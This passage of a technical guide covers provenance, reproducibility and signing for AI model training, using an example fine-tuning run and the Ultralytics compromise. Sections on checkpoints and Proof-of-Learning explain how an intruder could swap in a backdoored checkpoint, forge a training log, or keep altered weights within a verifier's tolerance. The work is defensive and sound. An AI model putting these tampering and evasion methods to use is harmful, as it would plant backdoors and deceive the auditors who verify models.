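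- *PS.3.2* is to collect, protect and share provenance data for every component of a release. In the AI profile this extends to the training libraries, frameworks and pipelines, and to any models derived from the first one. Booth and colleagues also recommend tracking which models learned from sensitive data, since people who may not see the data should perhaps not use the model either.
- *PW.6.2* is to choose approved configurations for build tools and use them. The profile's addition is to consider recording the tools' versions and features as part of the provenance.

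The profile rates PO.5.1 High, PO.3.3 and PS.3.2 Medium, and PW.6.2 Low. The low rating matters little in practice, because a training platform that already writes a record can add the tool versions with almost no extra work.

Booth and colleagues name two ways to carry out PS.3.2: a software bill of materials and SLSA, a specification for build records. Their 2025 draft for ordinary software mentions only the bill of materials.

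### Who writes the record

The provenance record for run 17 is more reliable if the build platform, the service that accepts jobs and starts them on machines, writes and signs it without help from the employee who starts the run. An employee writing the record by hand might forget an option typed at launch. A dishonest employee, or an intruder using the employee's account, could enter false information, and the signature would still be valid.

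SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades builds by how hard it would be to forge such a record. The current version, 1.2, has a Build Track with levels from 0 to 3 and adds a Source Track for how a project changes its code. The table is based on SLSA's *Build* page.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | The platform generates provenance, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes; anyone can forge the record |
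| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also keeps jobs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build, short of an exploit that most attackers could not manage |

A Level 2 platform may still be easy to attack, but it deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, because they can no longer falsify a record by accident or with a plausible excuse.

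The conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* offer a practical test for the top level, which is whether an attacker who fully controls a build job can still produce an attestation that others trust. Training jobs often fail this test because they sign their own output. Run 17 executes the company's script and well over a hundred libraries, any of which could be malicious. If the signing key is in the job's environment variables, a package like the fake torchtriton, which collected environment variables, could send the key to an attacker. The platform should therefore sign from outside the job.

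Level 3 gives the company a record that a malicious library cannot forge, but it does not stop the library from altering the weights, because the library is an input to the job and acts inside it. If the record includes the exact version of every library, the company can find each model it trained with the malicious one.

Many companies train on their own cluster of GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training) and use an outside service only to launch the jobs. How SLSA applies depends on which machine produces the record:

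- If the outside service writes the record and merely sends work to the cluster, the requirements apply to the service.
- If a cluster machine writes the record, they apply to that machine.
- If both contribute information, they apply to both.

Under SLSA, a build platform includes the people who run it. At a small company, the engineer who starts run 17 may also administer the cluster and be able to read the signing key. Such a company doesn't meet Level 3, whatever software it installs. It could move signing to a hosted platform or give the key to a team that doesn't train models.

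### A provenance statement for run 17

SLSA recommends writing provenance in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has three main parts: the *subject* (the files the statement is about), the *predicate type* (the kind of claim) and the *predicate* (the claim itself). SLSA defines the predicate for builds.

For the company's fine-tuning run, the contents might look like this. Real statements are JSON files with full digests and longer identifiers.

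```
subject
  weights, file 1 of 4     sha256 a1c4...
  (files 2 to 4 likewise)
predicateType              SLSA provenance, version 1
buildDefinition
  buildType                fine-tuning job, version 3
  externalParameters
    code repository        support-model
    configuration file     configs/run17.yaml
    seed                   4021
    launch options         none
  internalParameters
    hardware               2 machines, 8 GPUs each
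    GPU driver             version as installed
  resolvedDependencies
    base-model manifest    sha256 b730...
    support dataset        sha256 c95e...
    training code          git commit 4e9a...
    container image        sha256 d218...
    library lock file      sha256 e06b...
runDetails
  builder id               company training platform
  invocationId             run-17
  startedOn, finishedOn    08:12, 15:40
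  byproducts
    resolved configuration sha256 f3d7...
    training log           sha256 0b82...
```

The *external parameters* are values that a user of the platform can set. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so whoever verifies the statement must check them. At Level 3 the list must be complete, meaning an outsider has no other way to influence the build. If somebody launched the job with `forum_repeat=10`, that option would have to appear in the list. SLSA also advises keeping the list short by moving settings into files. The company's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is in the configuration file, and the commit fixes its contents.

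The *internal parameters* are values the platform sets. They are optional, because a verifier who trusts the platform does not need to check them. They are still worth recording for a training run, since different hardware can produce different weights from the same inputs.

The *resolved dependencies* are the files the job fetched. A single digest of the lock file identifies the whole list of library versions, provided the company keeps the file. The container image (a packaged copy of the operating system, tools and libraries that the job runs in) determines the rest of the software.

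SLSA requires only a best effort to list all dependencies, even at Level 3. An incomplete list might omit a helper script in an ordinary build, but in a training build it could omit the dataset's digest, so a provenance statement could satisfy Level 3 without identifying the data the model learned from. The company should set its own stricter rule and refuse to release weights unless the statement includes digests for both the base model and the dataset.

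The *byproducts* are other files that an investigator might need. SLSA's examples are logs and a digest of the fully evaluated configuration, which is the resolved configuration that reviewers checked before the run. Comparing this digest with one taken at approval shows whether the configuration changed before launch.

A SLSA build level applies to one build and not to the builds that produced its inputs. SLSA defines levels this way because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had reached it. An acquirer who sees "Build L3" on the company's weights learns that the record of one day's fine-tuning is hard to forge, but learns nothing about the far longer training that produced the base model.

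### Data of unknown origin

Leaving a field blank does not meet PW.3.2 when the origin of some data is unknown. SLSA treats unset, null and empty fields the same, so a reader can't tell whether the origin is unknown, the company withheld it or somebody forgot to record it.

The format allows annotations on each dependency, which the company can use to state the gaps. For the support dataset, it might write "38,000 pairs by employees; 2,000 pairs from public forum, authors unverified". For the base model, it might write "training data: not known to us". A third annotation could note that the support records contain customers' personal details, which would meet the recommendation to track models trained on sensitive data.

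Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider disclosing where their training data came from. A developer can include a digest of the dataset in that disclosure without publishing the dataset, because nobody can work back from the digest of a large file to its contents. An auditor with permission to see the records can compute their digest and confirm that it matches the published one. Publishing a digest for every question-and-answer pair would be less safe, since somebody who guessed the exact wording of a short pair could confirm the guess.

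### The Ultralytics compromise of December 2024

Ultralytics is a widely used Python library for training and running image-recognition models. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack between 4 and 7 December 2024 that put a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. PyPI removed the malicious packages, which had been available for more than 12 hours.

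The project built its releases on GitHub Actions, a hosted service that runs build jobs, and uploaded them using PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives a named build workflow a short-lived credential for each upload so no developer has to store a password. The workflow also supplied a signed attestation of where the package came from with each upload.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first malicious releases to the build cache. GitHub Actions can cache files from one job and reuse them in later jobs. The attacker targeted this cache, and the build job used it while assembling the package. As with LiteLLM in March 2026, a source code review would not have caught this.

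The attestations showed investigators that the first releases had come through the project's normal workflow and had not been uploaded with a stolen password. The malicious code was therefore either in the repository already or added during the build.

In the second round, the attacker used an API token (a long-lived upload password) that was still available to the workflow. PyPI thinks it may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which showed that they were illegitimate. Schulz and colleagues attribute all four releases to the compromised workflow, but PyPI had the upload records, so its account is more reliable on this point.

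The attestations did not stop anyone from installing the packages. PyPI expects that installers will eventually record what provenance a package normally has and detect when it is missing. Such a check would have caught the second round but accepted the first, because those packages came from the expected workflow in the expected repository and had genuine attestations confirming it.

SLSA provenance also does not directly record communication between a job and a build cache, so readers of a statement have to trust that the platform named in it keeps caches from affecting the result. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and the attack on Ultralytics is an example of what happens without that separation.

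Converting a large dataset into tokens takes time, so a training pipeline often caches the tokens on a shared disk for the next run. If run 17 reads tokens that run 16 saved, the digest of the original dataset shows only what should have gone into the model, because anybody who could write to the shared disk could have changed the tokens. The company can make each release run convert the data again, or it can list the digest of the token file as a dependency and compare it with one from a trusted conversion.

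PyPI also recommends revoking old credentials. A company that moves its releases to a signing platform should delete every token that still allows direct uploads to the registry. Otherwise an attacker can bypass the platform, as happened in the second round.

### Interruptions during a training run

The statement for run 17 describes a job that ran without interruption from 08:12 to 15:40. Describing a build as one uninterrupted job suits a compiler, which finishes in minutes or hours and starts again from the beginning if it fails. The company's run is short for machine learning, at 1,875 steps (three passes through 40,000 pairs in batches of 64). Training a large model from scratch can take weeks or months on thousands of GPUs.

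Machines fail during long training runs, so the training program saves checkpoints and restarts from the latest one. A replacement machine may have a different driver from the one that failed. Engineers also lower the learning rate, skip a batch of bad data or go back to an earlier checkpoint when the model stops improving. If an engineer logs in to a running job and changes a value by hand, the list of external parameters is no longer complete and the run does not meet Level 3.

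Checkpoints are a bigger problem for the record. Suppose a machine fails at step 1,130 of run 17, and the latest checkpoint is from step 1,000. While the job is down, an intruder replaces that checkpoint with one that contains a backdoor. The job restarts, loads the replacement and finishes normally. The final statement correctly lists the base model, dataset, code and container but omits the replacement checkpoint, even though the weights come partly from it.

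Code review can't fully check a training run, because each restart depends on a large binary file, and people and tools can't easily review binary files. PyPI advises projects not to accept them from contributors for this reason, but a training run can't avoid using them.

### A chain of checkpoint digests

The platform can close the gap by treating each uninterrupted stretch of training as a separate build with its own signed statement. SLSA allows this, because the input to one build may be the output of another. Whenever the job saves a checkpoint, the platform records its digest, and when a job restarts, the platform computes the digest of the checkpoint it is about to load. For run 17, with two interruptions, the statements would form this chain:

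| Part of the run | Starts from | Ends with | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 1,000 | b730... (base model) | 51aa... | A machine failed at step 1,130, so the last 130 steps were lost |
| Steps 1,001 to 1,500 | 51aa... | 7e0c... | An engineer stopped the run to halve the learning rate |
| Steps 1,501 to 1,875 | 7e0c... | 93d5... | Training finished |
| Conversion for release | 93d5... | a1c4... (weights for release) | The platform wrote the four files |

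Each part's starting digest has to match the previous part's final digest. If an intruder had swapped the checkpoint after the failure, the starting digest in the second row would not have been 51aa..., and the platform could have refused to continue.

The conversion statement in the last row is easy to forget. After training, a separate program extracts the weights from the checkpoint, rounds them to 2 bytes each and divides them into the files that users download. These files have different digests from the checkpoint, so without that statement, the chain ends at the checkpoint, which nobody outside the company receives.

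For the chain to work, the digest has to cover everything that affects the rest of the run. That includes the optimizer's state (running averages that help set the size of each adjustment to the weights), the state of the random-number generator and the position in the dataset. An intruder could change what the model learns next by altering the optimizer's state, even without touching the weights.

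The same structure can record interventions during training. An engineer who halves the learning rate commits a new configuration file and starts a new part of the run from the last checkpoint. The statement for that part contains the new commit, and the engineer adds a note saying why the change was made and who approved it. If the team abandons some steps and goes back to an earlier checkpoint, it should keep the statements for the abandoned steps too. An acquirer doesn't need them, but they might help an investigator find out what went wrong.

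On a large run, each machine saves its own portion of the checkpoint. The platform can list the digests of all the portions in a manifest and use the manifest's digest in the chain. It should also record the container digest and driver version on every machine, because one machine with an altered library can affect the weights on all the others.

Computing the digests takes little time. If a checkpoint of the company's model stores a 2-byte copy of each weight and three 4-byte optimizer numbers per weight, it takes up 8 billion × 14 bytes, or 112 GB. Each of the 16 GPUs holds 7 GB of that. Hashing these portions in parallel, at 1 GB per second each, takes about seven seconds per checkpoint. Run 17 saves only four checkpoints if it saves one every 500 steps and one at the end.

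Storage is the larger expense. Saving a checkpoint every hour during a 60-day run on a model of the same size would produce 1,440 checkpoints, or about 161 TB. Their digests would fit in 46 KB. SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file as a byproduct and suggests keeping those that are likely to be useful and hard to reproduce. The company could keep every digest, along with the checkpoints at which the run restarted or somebody intervened, but nobody could examine the model at the stages whose checkpoints were deleted.

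A complete chain shows that no one swapped a file between one part of the run and the next, but not that the training code produced each checkpoint, since a compromised job could write arbitrary numbers into the next one. Checking that would require rerunning part of the training or using hardware attestation of the program that ran.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials records different information from a provenance statement, and two common formats for it can describe models. SPDX 3.0 has profiles for AI systems and datasets. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for the kind of information found in a model card (a short document about a model's purpose, training and limits).

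SLSA's developers compare a bill of materials to the list of ingredients on a food packet, and their own specification to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the list believable. People mostly use bills of materials to look for known vulnerabilities and check licences, which requires detailed information about every component. Provenance is less detailed, and a SLSA entry for a dependency doesn't need a version number or a licence. The developers concluded that the existing bill-of-materials formats did not suit their purpose.

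With ordinary software the two records overlap, because the libraries used in a build often end up inside the product. Weight files contain no libraries, so a list of the release's contents need not include PyTorch, even if PyTorch computed all the weights. A company that relies on a bill of materials for the released files could therefore leave out the training libraries, which PS.3.2.R1 specifically recommends tracking. It needs either a second bill of materials for the training container or a provenance statement that refers to the lock file.

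After the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, a bill of materials for a company's training container would have shown within minutes whether the container included LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. The provenance statements would have shown which training runs used that container and which weight files those runs produced. The company would have needed both records to decide which models to withdraw.

The records also change at different times. Under PS.3.2, the 2025 draft gives the example of updating provenance data whenever a component changes. If the company corrects its chat template, it has to update the bill of materials for the release, but the training statement for the weights remains valid because the weights haven't changed.

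A bill of materials can be wrong or forged. SLSA's developers suggest using provenance to show how it was created. The training platform could generate the bill of materials from the container it is about to run, then include the bill's digest as a subject of a signed statement. An acquirer could then confirm that the list came from the platform and not from someone who wrote it later to answer a questionnaire.

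## Rebuilding a model to check it

The chain of checkpoint digests for run 17 does not show whether the training program computed each checkpoint from the data. An engineer with the same doubt about an ordinary program would rebuild it and compare the two builds.

Booth and colleagues mention rebuilding in two examples in their 2025 draft. In the PO.3.2 example, a producer sets up the technologies and processes that reproducible builds need. A rebuilt copy can then be compared with the published file, which it must match bit for bit. In the PW.4.1 example, an organization that cannot confirm a binary's integrity or provenance verifies the source code and builds its own binary from it. The new binary replaces the suspect one, so it only has to work.

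### What a rebuild needs

The developers of several free operating systems, including Debian, Tails and NixOS, have put substantial effort into reproducible builds. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, explains that they wanted a defence against compromised build servers. If the Ultralytics package had been reproducible, anyone who rebuilt it from the public repository would have got a file that differed from the malicious one on PyPI. The usual obstacles are small, such as dates and folder names that a compiler writes into its output, and a project can remove them permanently.

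Rebuilding a model's weights takes all the inputs of the training build, including the random numbers actually drawn, and Hatta points out that no subset is enough. In the AI profile, Booth and colleagues recommend considering reproducibility when choosing a model's architecture and training techniques (PO.1.1.R2), but they set no standard for how closely a rebuilt model should match the original. They also recommend considering the time and expense of rebuilding a model when planning the response to a vulnerability (RV.2.2.R1).

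Replacing weights is easier than comparing them in one respect, because the new weights don't have to match the old ones. But the result is a new model, and PW.8.2.R2 calls for testing it again.

### Why the same inputs can give different weights

Computers store most numbers used in training in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits. When a program adds a very large number to a very small one, rounding can remove the small one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰.

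- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the first addition.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first.

The company also added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, zero. Errors of that size are harmless in a single sum, but they can grow during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Two runs that differ in the last digit at step 1 can be far apart by step 1,875.

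The order of additions varies for several reasons:

- *Parallel sums.* A GPU divides a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core is fastest that time. A programmer can prevent this by fixing the order in which the shares are combined, sometimes at the cost of making cores wait.
- *Different kernels.* A kernel is the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Two versions of a library may contain kernels that divide the same sum differently.
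- *Different hardware.* GPU types differ in their number of cores and the size of their memory caches, so the same library divides the work differently on each. Splitting a run across a different number of GPUs has a similar effect.
- *Data order.* If several processes load the data and the training program takes whichever batch arrives first, the model may see the examples in another order.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same seed and the library's deterministic settings switched on. Runs repeated exactly on the same type of GPU but ended with different weights on different types, and the gap grew as training went on. Reordering the data changed the weights much more than changing the GPU did, so a rebuild that gets the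 data order wrong will not match.

### Repeating an answer

Thinking Machines Lab mainly studied inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Users had noticed that a model could answer the same question differently even when the software always picked the most probable next token. The company found that a language model's forward pass (the calculation that turns a question into an answer) normally contains no race between GPU cores, which many people had blamed for the differences.

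The cause was the varying number of requests that a server processes in one batch. Batches are larger when the server is busy, and the kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

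All 1,000 answers were identical when the kernels always added in the same order, whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. The improved version took about 62% longer than the standard software, although the company had made little effort to optimize it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work.

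Deterministic inference lets a company repeat a test of a model exactly, but it helps the company rebuild the weights only in reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers serve as training data and have to be repeatable too. Run 17 uses a fixed set of written pairs, so its developers only have to deal with nondeterminism in training itself.

### Repeating a training run

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. FlashAttention is a widely used program for the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, and Thinking Machines Lab says its backward pass is much slower without the race between cores. One popular version avoids the race but does 40% more arithmetic.

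Developers have since reduced the slowdown from deterministic training. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard practice in industry, and better scheduling can make the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the backward pass takes 24% longer in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode and 19% longer in FlashAttention-4's. With the paper's own kernel, a whole training step of a 1-billion-parameter model took within 0.5% of the time it took with the nondeterministic kernels.

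Three *FoldAttention* training runs from scratch, each of 2,000 steps, produced bit-for-bit identical weights. Each run used only about 32 million tokens (16,000 per step), a tiny fraction of what a commercial model is trained on, and the speed figures come from the developers themselves. Still, the experiment suggests that exact repetition can be fast enough to consider if the second run uses the same type of hardware.

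| Obstacle | Can settings remove it? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices and data order | Yes, by fixing the seeds and the loading order | Very little |
| Races between GPU cores | Yes, with deterministic kernels | From under 1% of a training step to about a quarter more time for attention's backward pass |
| Different software versions | Yes, by using the same container and driver | None in speed, but the old versions have to remain available |
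| Different GPU types | Not by settings alone | Srivastava and colleagues' method, described below, took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long |
| Cost of a second run | No | Up to the full cost of the first |
| Missing data | No | No amount of computing replaces them |

Computing time and missing data are the hardest obstacles to rebuilding large models. A 60-day training run takes another 60 days to repeat on the same number of GPUs. According to Hatta, a developer may be unable to share the training data because they contain personal information or copyrighted works, or because the developer collected them under a legal exception that doesn't cover redistribution. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI allows for this by requiring only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. An acquirer can't use such a system to check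 the original model's digest.

### A second run of run 17

Rebuilding is easier for the company than for the developer of its base model. Run 17 lasted less than eight hours on 16 GPUs, and the company has the data. It could repeat the run overnight on separate machines with the same type of GPU, then compare the digests of the final weights. Anyone trying to falsify both runs would have to control both sets of machines.

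The second run needs the same inputs as the first, and the provenance record lists them. It also needs the same interventions, so if an engineer halved the learning rate after step 1,500, the second run has to halve it at the same step. If the final digests differ, the company can compare the digests of the saved checkpoints to find where the runs diverged. A difference that begins at step 1 probably comes from a wrong driver or library. One that begins between steps 1,000 and 1,500, when all earlier checkpoints matched, deserves an investigation.

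A model may be unsafe even if its rebuild matches the original. Both runs install the libraries in the same lock file, so a malicious library could alter both sets of weights in the same way. Both also learn from the same examples, including any poisoned ones.

Outsiders can't repeat run 17, because the support records contain customers' personal details. The company could give an auditor access to the records under a confidentiality agreement, but the auditor would still have to start from the downloaded base model, whose training nobody outside its developer can repeat.

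### Rerunning part of the training

For longer runs, a verifier can repeat selected segments instead of the whole run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log for this purpose. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples were used in between, the signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier loads one saved checkpoint, trains up to the next and compares the result with the trainer's checkpoint.

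Because they expected some numerical noise, they allowed a tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) puts the test in one line:

*d*(*W*ᵢ₊₁, *g*(*W*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ *ε*

Here *W*ᵢ is a saved checkpoint, *x*ᵢ the data used next, and *g* the training procedure. The function *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and *ε* is the largest distance the verifier accepts. The log is valid if every segment passes.

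A verifier who checks only some of the segments saves computing time but may miss the altered ones. If *k* of *n* segments were altered and the verifier reruns *m* at random, the chance of missing all the altered ones is C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For one altered segment this simplifies to 1 − *m*/*n*. With 1,000 segments the chances are:

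| Segments rerun | Chance of missing 1 altered segment | Chance of missing all of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 250 | 75% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 950 | 5% | Practically zero |

The verifier has to repeat 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching one altered segment, so spot checks save almost no work in that case. They work much better against widespread cheating, such as a hired training service that skips a tenth of the work to save money. An intruder who replaces the weights once needs only one bad segment, and the digest chain is the better defence if the swap happens between segments. Spot checks are therefore most useful for finding repeated cheating in a training job.

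The trainer must commit to the checkpoints' digests before learning which segments the verifier has chosen, or it could alter the log afterwards. It also has to keep the checkpoints themselves, because deleting most of them to save space limits which segments anyone can rerun.

### How a tolerance leaves room for changes

The distance between two checkpoints reduces billions of differences to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can therefore fall within the same tolerance.

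Suppose honest reruns of a segment of the company's model typically differ by 0.00001 per weight. The usual measure of distance squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. For 8 billion weights that gives about 0.9, so the verifier has to accept at least that much. An attacker could change only 10,000 weights by about 0.009 each, roughly 900 times the normal difference, and the segment would still pass. It is uncertain whether so few weights can hold a useful backdoor, but the test wouldn't rule one out.

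Small changes can also add up. The verifier starts each segment from the trainer's own checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't include anything that went wrong earlier. Noise from honest training points in random directions and partly cancels, but an attacker can push the weights in the same direction in all 1,000 segments and stay within the tolerance every time.

The same weakness lets someone forge a log of training that never happened. A forger who has only the final weights could draw a straight line to them from a random starting point and mark off "checkpoints" closer together than *ε*. Every segment will pass if the forger also claims a learning rate so low that real training would hardly move the weights. A verifier can reject implausible settings, but must first decide which settings those are.

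Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers on ways to defeat Proof-of-Learning, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They attribute the weakness of comparing weights to errors from nondeterminism. If the verifier can repeat the training exactly, *ε* can be zero, which leaves no room for small changes. Deterministic kernels are therefore worth some loss of speed for anyone who expects an audit.

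Srivastava and colleagues briefly describe another approach, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took in 2023. A model tends to do a little better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it has not yet trained on. A verifier can look for this temporary effect in the checkpoints to test whether the trainer used the declared data. The procedure resists several known attacks on Proof-of-Learning, but it works only for supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and relies on the temporary effect, which may not always occur. A statistical test like this would probably detect a missing block of data more easily than 50 added forum pairs.

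### Getting the same result on different GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to repeat a training run on a different type of GPU. In their method, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Differences between GPUs begin in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make two GPUs' results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. In decimal terms, one GPU might calculate 2.4999 and another 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded any number close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice where its own result would otherwise round differently.

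They tested the method on two models and every pairing of three GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly in every case. In an unoptimized prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. They list slow higher-precision arithmetic as one of the method's limitations.

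The main difficulty is storage. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per step after compression, or roughly 43 GB for one pass through 1.1 million tokens. The auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices at each step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones, so the trainer has to save them all.

Once two parties can produce identical weights, they can settle a dispute with little computation. Each arranges the digests of its checkpoints in a *Merkle tree*, in which every digest above the bottom row covers the two below it, up to a single digest at the top. If the top digests differ, the parties compare the digests of the two halves and repeat the process within the first half that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first segment on which they disagree, and a judge can then rerun only that segment.

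A dishonest trainer might try to exploit the rounding log. If *n* numbers fall close to a rounding boundary, the trainer can pick the model it likes best from 2ⁿ possible models. All of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't use this to plant a backdoor of its choice, but Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis to later work.

The company's model is almost 70 times the size of GPT-2, and run 17 used 16 GPUs at once. Srivastava and colleagues left training on several machines to future work. For now, an auditor who can rent the same type of GPU should do that instead.

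### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who repeats a training run has to see the data and weights. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the trainer could show that it had carried out a calculation correctly without revealing either. The auditor would check a short mathematical proof instead of repeating the run.

The difficulty is the time it takes to create the proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step, on a batch of 16 images, for a model with 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds for a comparable step. At 22 minutes per step, the 1,875 steps of run 17 would take almost 29 days if the company's model were that size. It is 800 times as large, and if the time grew in proportion, the proof would take more than 60 years.

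In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still call proofs of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for models of the type that the company uses. Their narrower proof shows how well the finished weights perform on text that an auditor has specified. The trainer first commits to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The work required doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For the operations they covered, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

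Such a proof would be useful to a customer of a company that keeps its weights secret. It adds little for an open-weight model, because an acquirer can download the weights and run the same test. The proof does not identify the model's training data or the program that trained it in either case.

### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100 GPU, can run a job in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor computes a digest of the software loaded into this area and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A verifier checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the approved training program.

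This avoids most of the obstacles to rebuilding. Nobody has to repeat the run, so neither rounding nor the cost of a second run matters, and the data can stay private. It would also help a small company whose engineer both starts the training and administers the cluster, because the engineer couldn't access the signing key inside the chip.

The hardware's digest covers only the software, so the company must have the training program compute digests of the dataset, the base model and the final weights and include them in the signed report. The hardware will still produce a valid report if the approved container holds a malicious library, because it attests to which software ran, not whether that software is safe.

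A verifier must also trust that the manufacturer designed the protected area without serious flaws and kept the keys secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the client loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Run 17 depends on 16 chips staying secure, and a large training run may depend on thousands, some in buildings where an attacker can handle the machines. Srivastava and colleagues also mention a performance penalty but give no figure.

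The trainer has to arrange hardware attestation before the run begins, and has to save checkpoints during the run if anyone is to repeat a segment later. The company can do both for run 18 but neither for the base model, whose training ended before the company downloaded it.

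## Hashing, signing and archiving the weights

The last provenance statement for run 17 lists the digests of four weight files. The company still has to add the five smaller files, test the model and upload everything to a public registry, and somebody could change a file during any of these steps. Three SSDF tasks cover this stage. PS.1.3 protects the weights in storage, PS.2.1 gives acquirers a way to check what they received, and PS.3.1 preserves a copy of the release with its records.

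### From finished files to a signed release

The company can carry out the three tasks in six steps:

1. *Freeze the files.* An employee copies the nine files to a folder that nobody can write to, and the company runs its final tests on that copy. If an engineer later corrects the chat template, the release goes back to this step.
2. *Hash each file.* The release job computes nine digests and compares those of the weights with run 17's conversion statement. A mismatch means that the weights changed after training.
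3. *Build the manifest* from the nine file names and digests.
4. *Sign the manifest*, after a second employee has approved the digests.
5. *Publish.* The signature goes to the registry as a separate file. On its own website, the company states which key or identity signs its models and gives the manifest's digest.
6. *Archive* the files, the manifest, the signature and the records of the run.

The website matters because an intruder at the registry can replace the company's signature with one made with the intruder's own key. Acquirers will notice only if they learned elsewhere which key to expect. The intruder could also delete the signature, so that the company appears never to have signed the model. The company can prevent this by announcing that every release after a certain date is signed.

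*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. It also describes a second attestation at publication as worthwhile. The company does both. Its training platform signs the conversion statement, and its release job signs the manifest. The comparison in step 2 connects them.

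### The OpenSSF format and tool

If nine model files are signed separately, an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's chat template, and all nine signatures would still verify. CoSAI therefore recommends one signature over a manifest of the whole model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing specification (OMS) defines a format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it on the foundation's behalf in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signature is a separate file, so the format works with any type of model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

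The accompanying tool comes from Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that provides services for signing software. As Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains, the tool signs a model as follows:

1. It computes a digest for every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file paths and digests into an in-toto statement, the format that SLSA recommends for provenance.
3. It puts the statement in an envelope and signs it.
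4. It adds whatever a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one file, for example `model.sig`.

The manifest cannot contain the digest of the signature file, which doesn't exist yet. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool also skips files belonging to the version-control system Git and any path the signer names. If it finds a symbolic link (a pointer to a file stored elsewhere), it stops with an error unless the signer has allowed such links.

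Producers should be careful about which paths they exclude from signing, because their exclusions can determine what every acquirer checks. Since version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool records the excluded files in the signature and can skip them automatically during verification. Most producers shouldn't copy the example in Sigstore's documentation, which excludes `README.md`. Booth and colleagues include documentation in PS.2.1.R1, and a model's README often contains the commands for installing and loading it. An intruder could add a malicious command to an excluded README without invalidating the signature.

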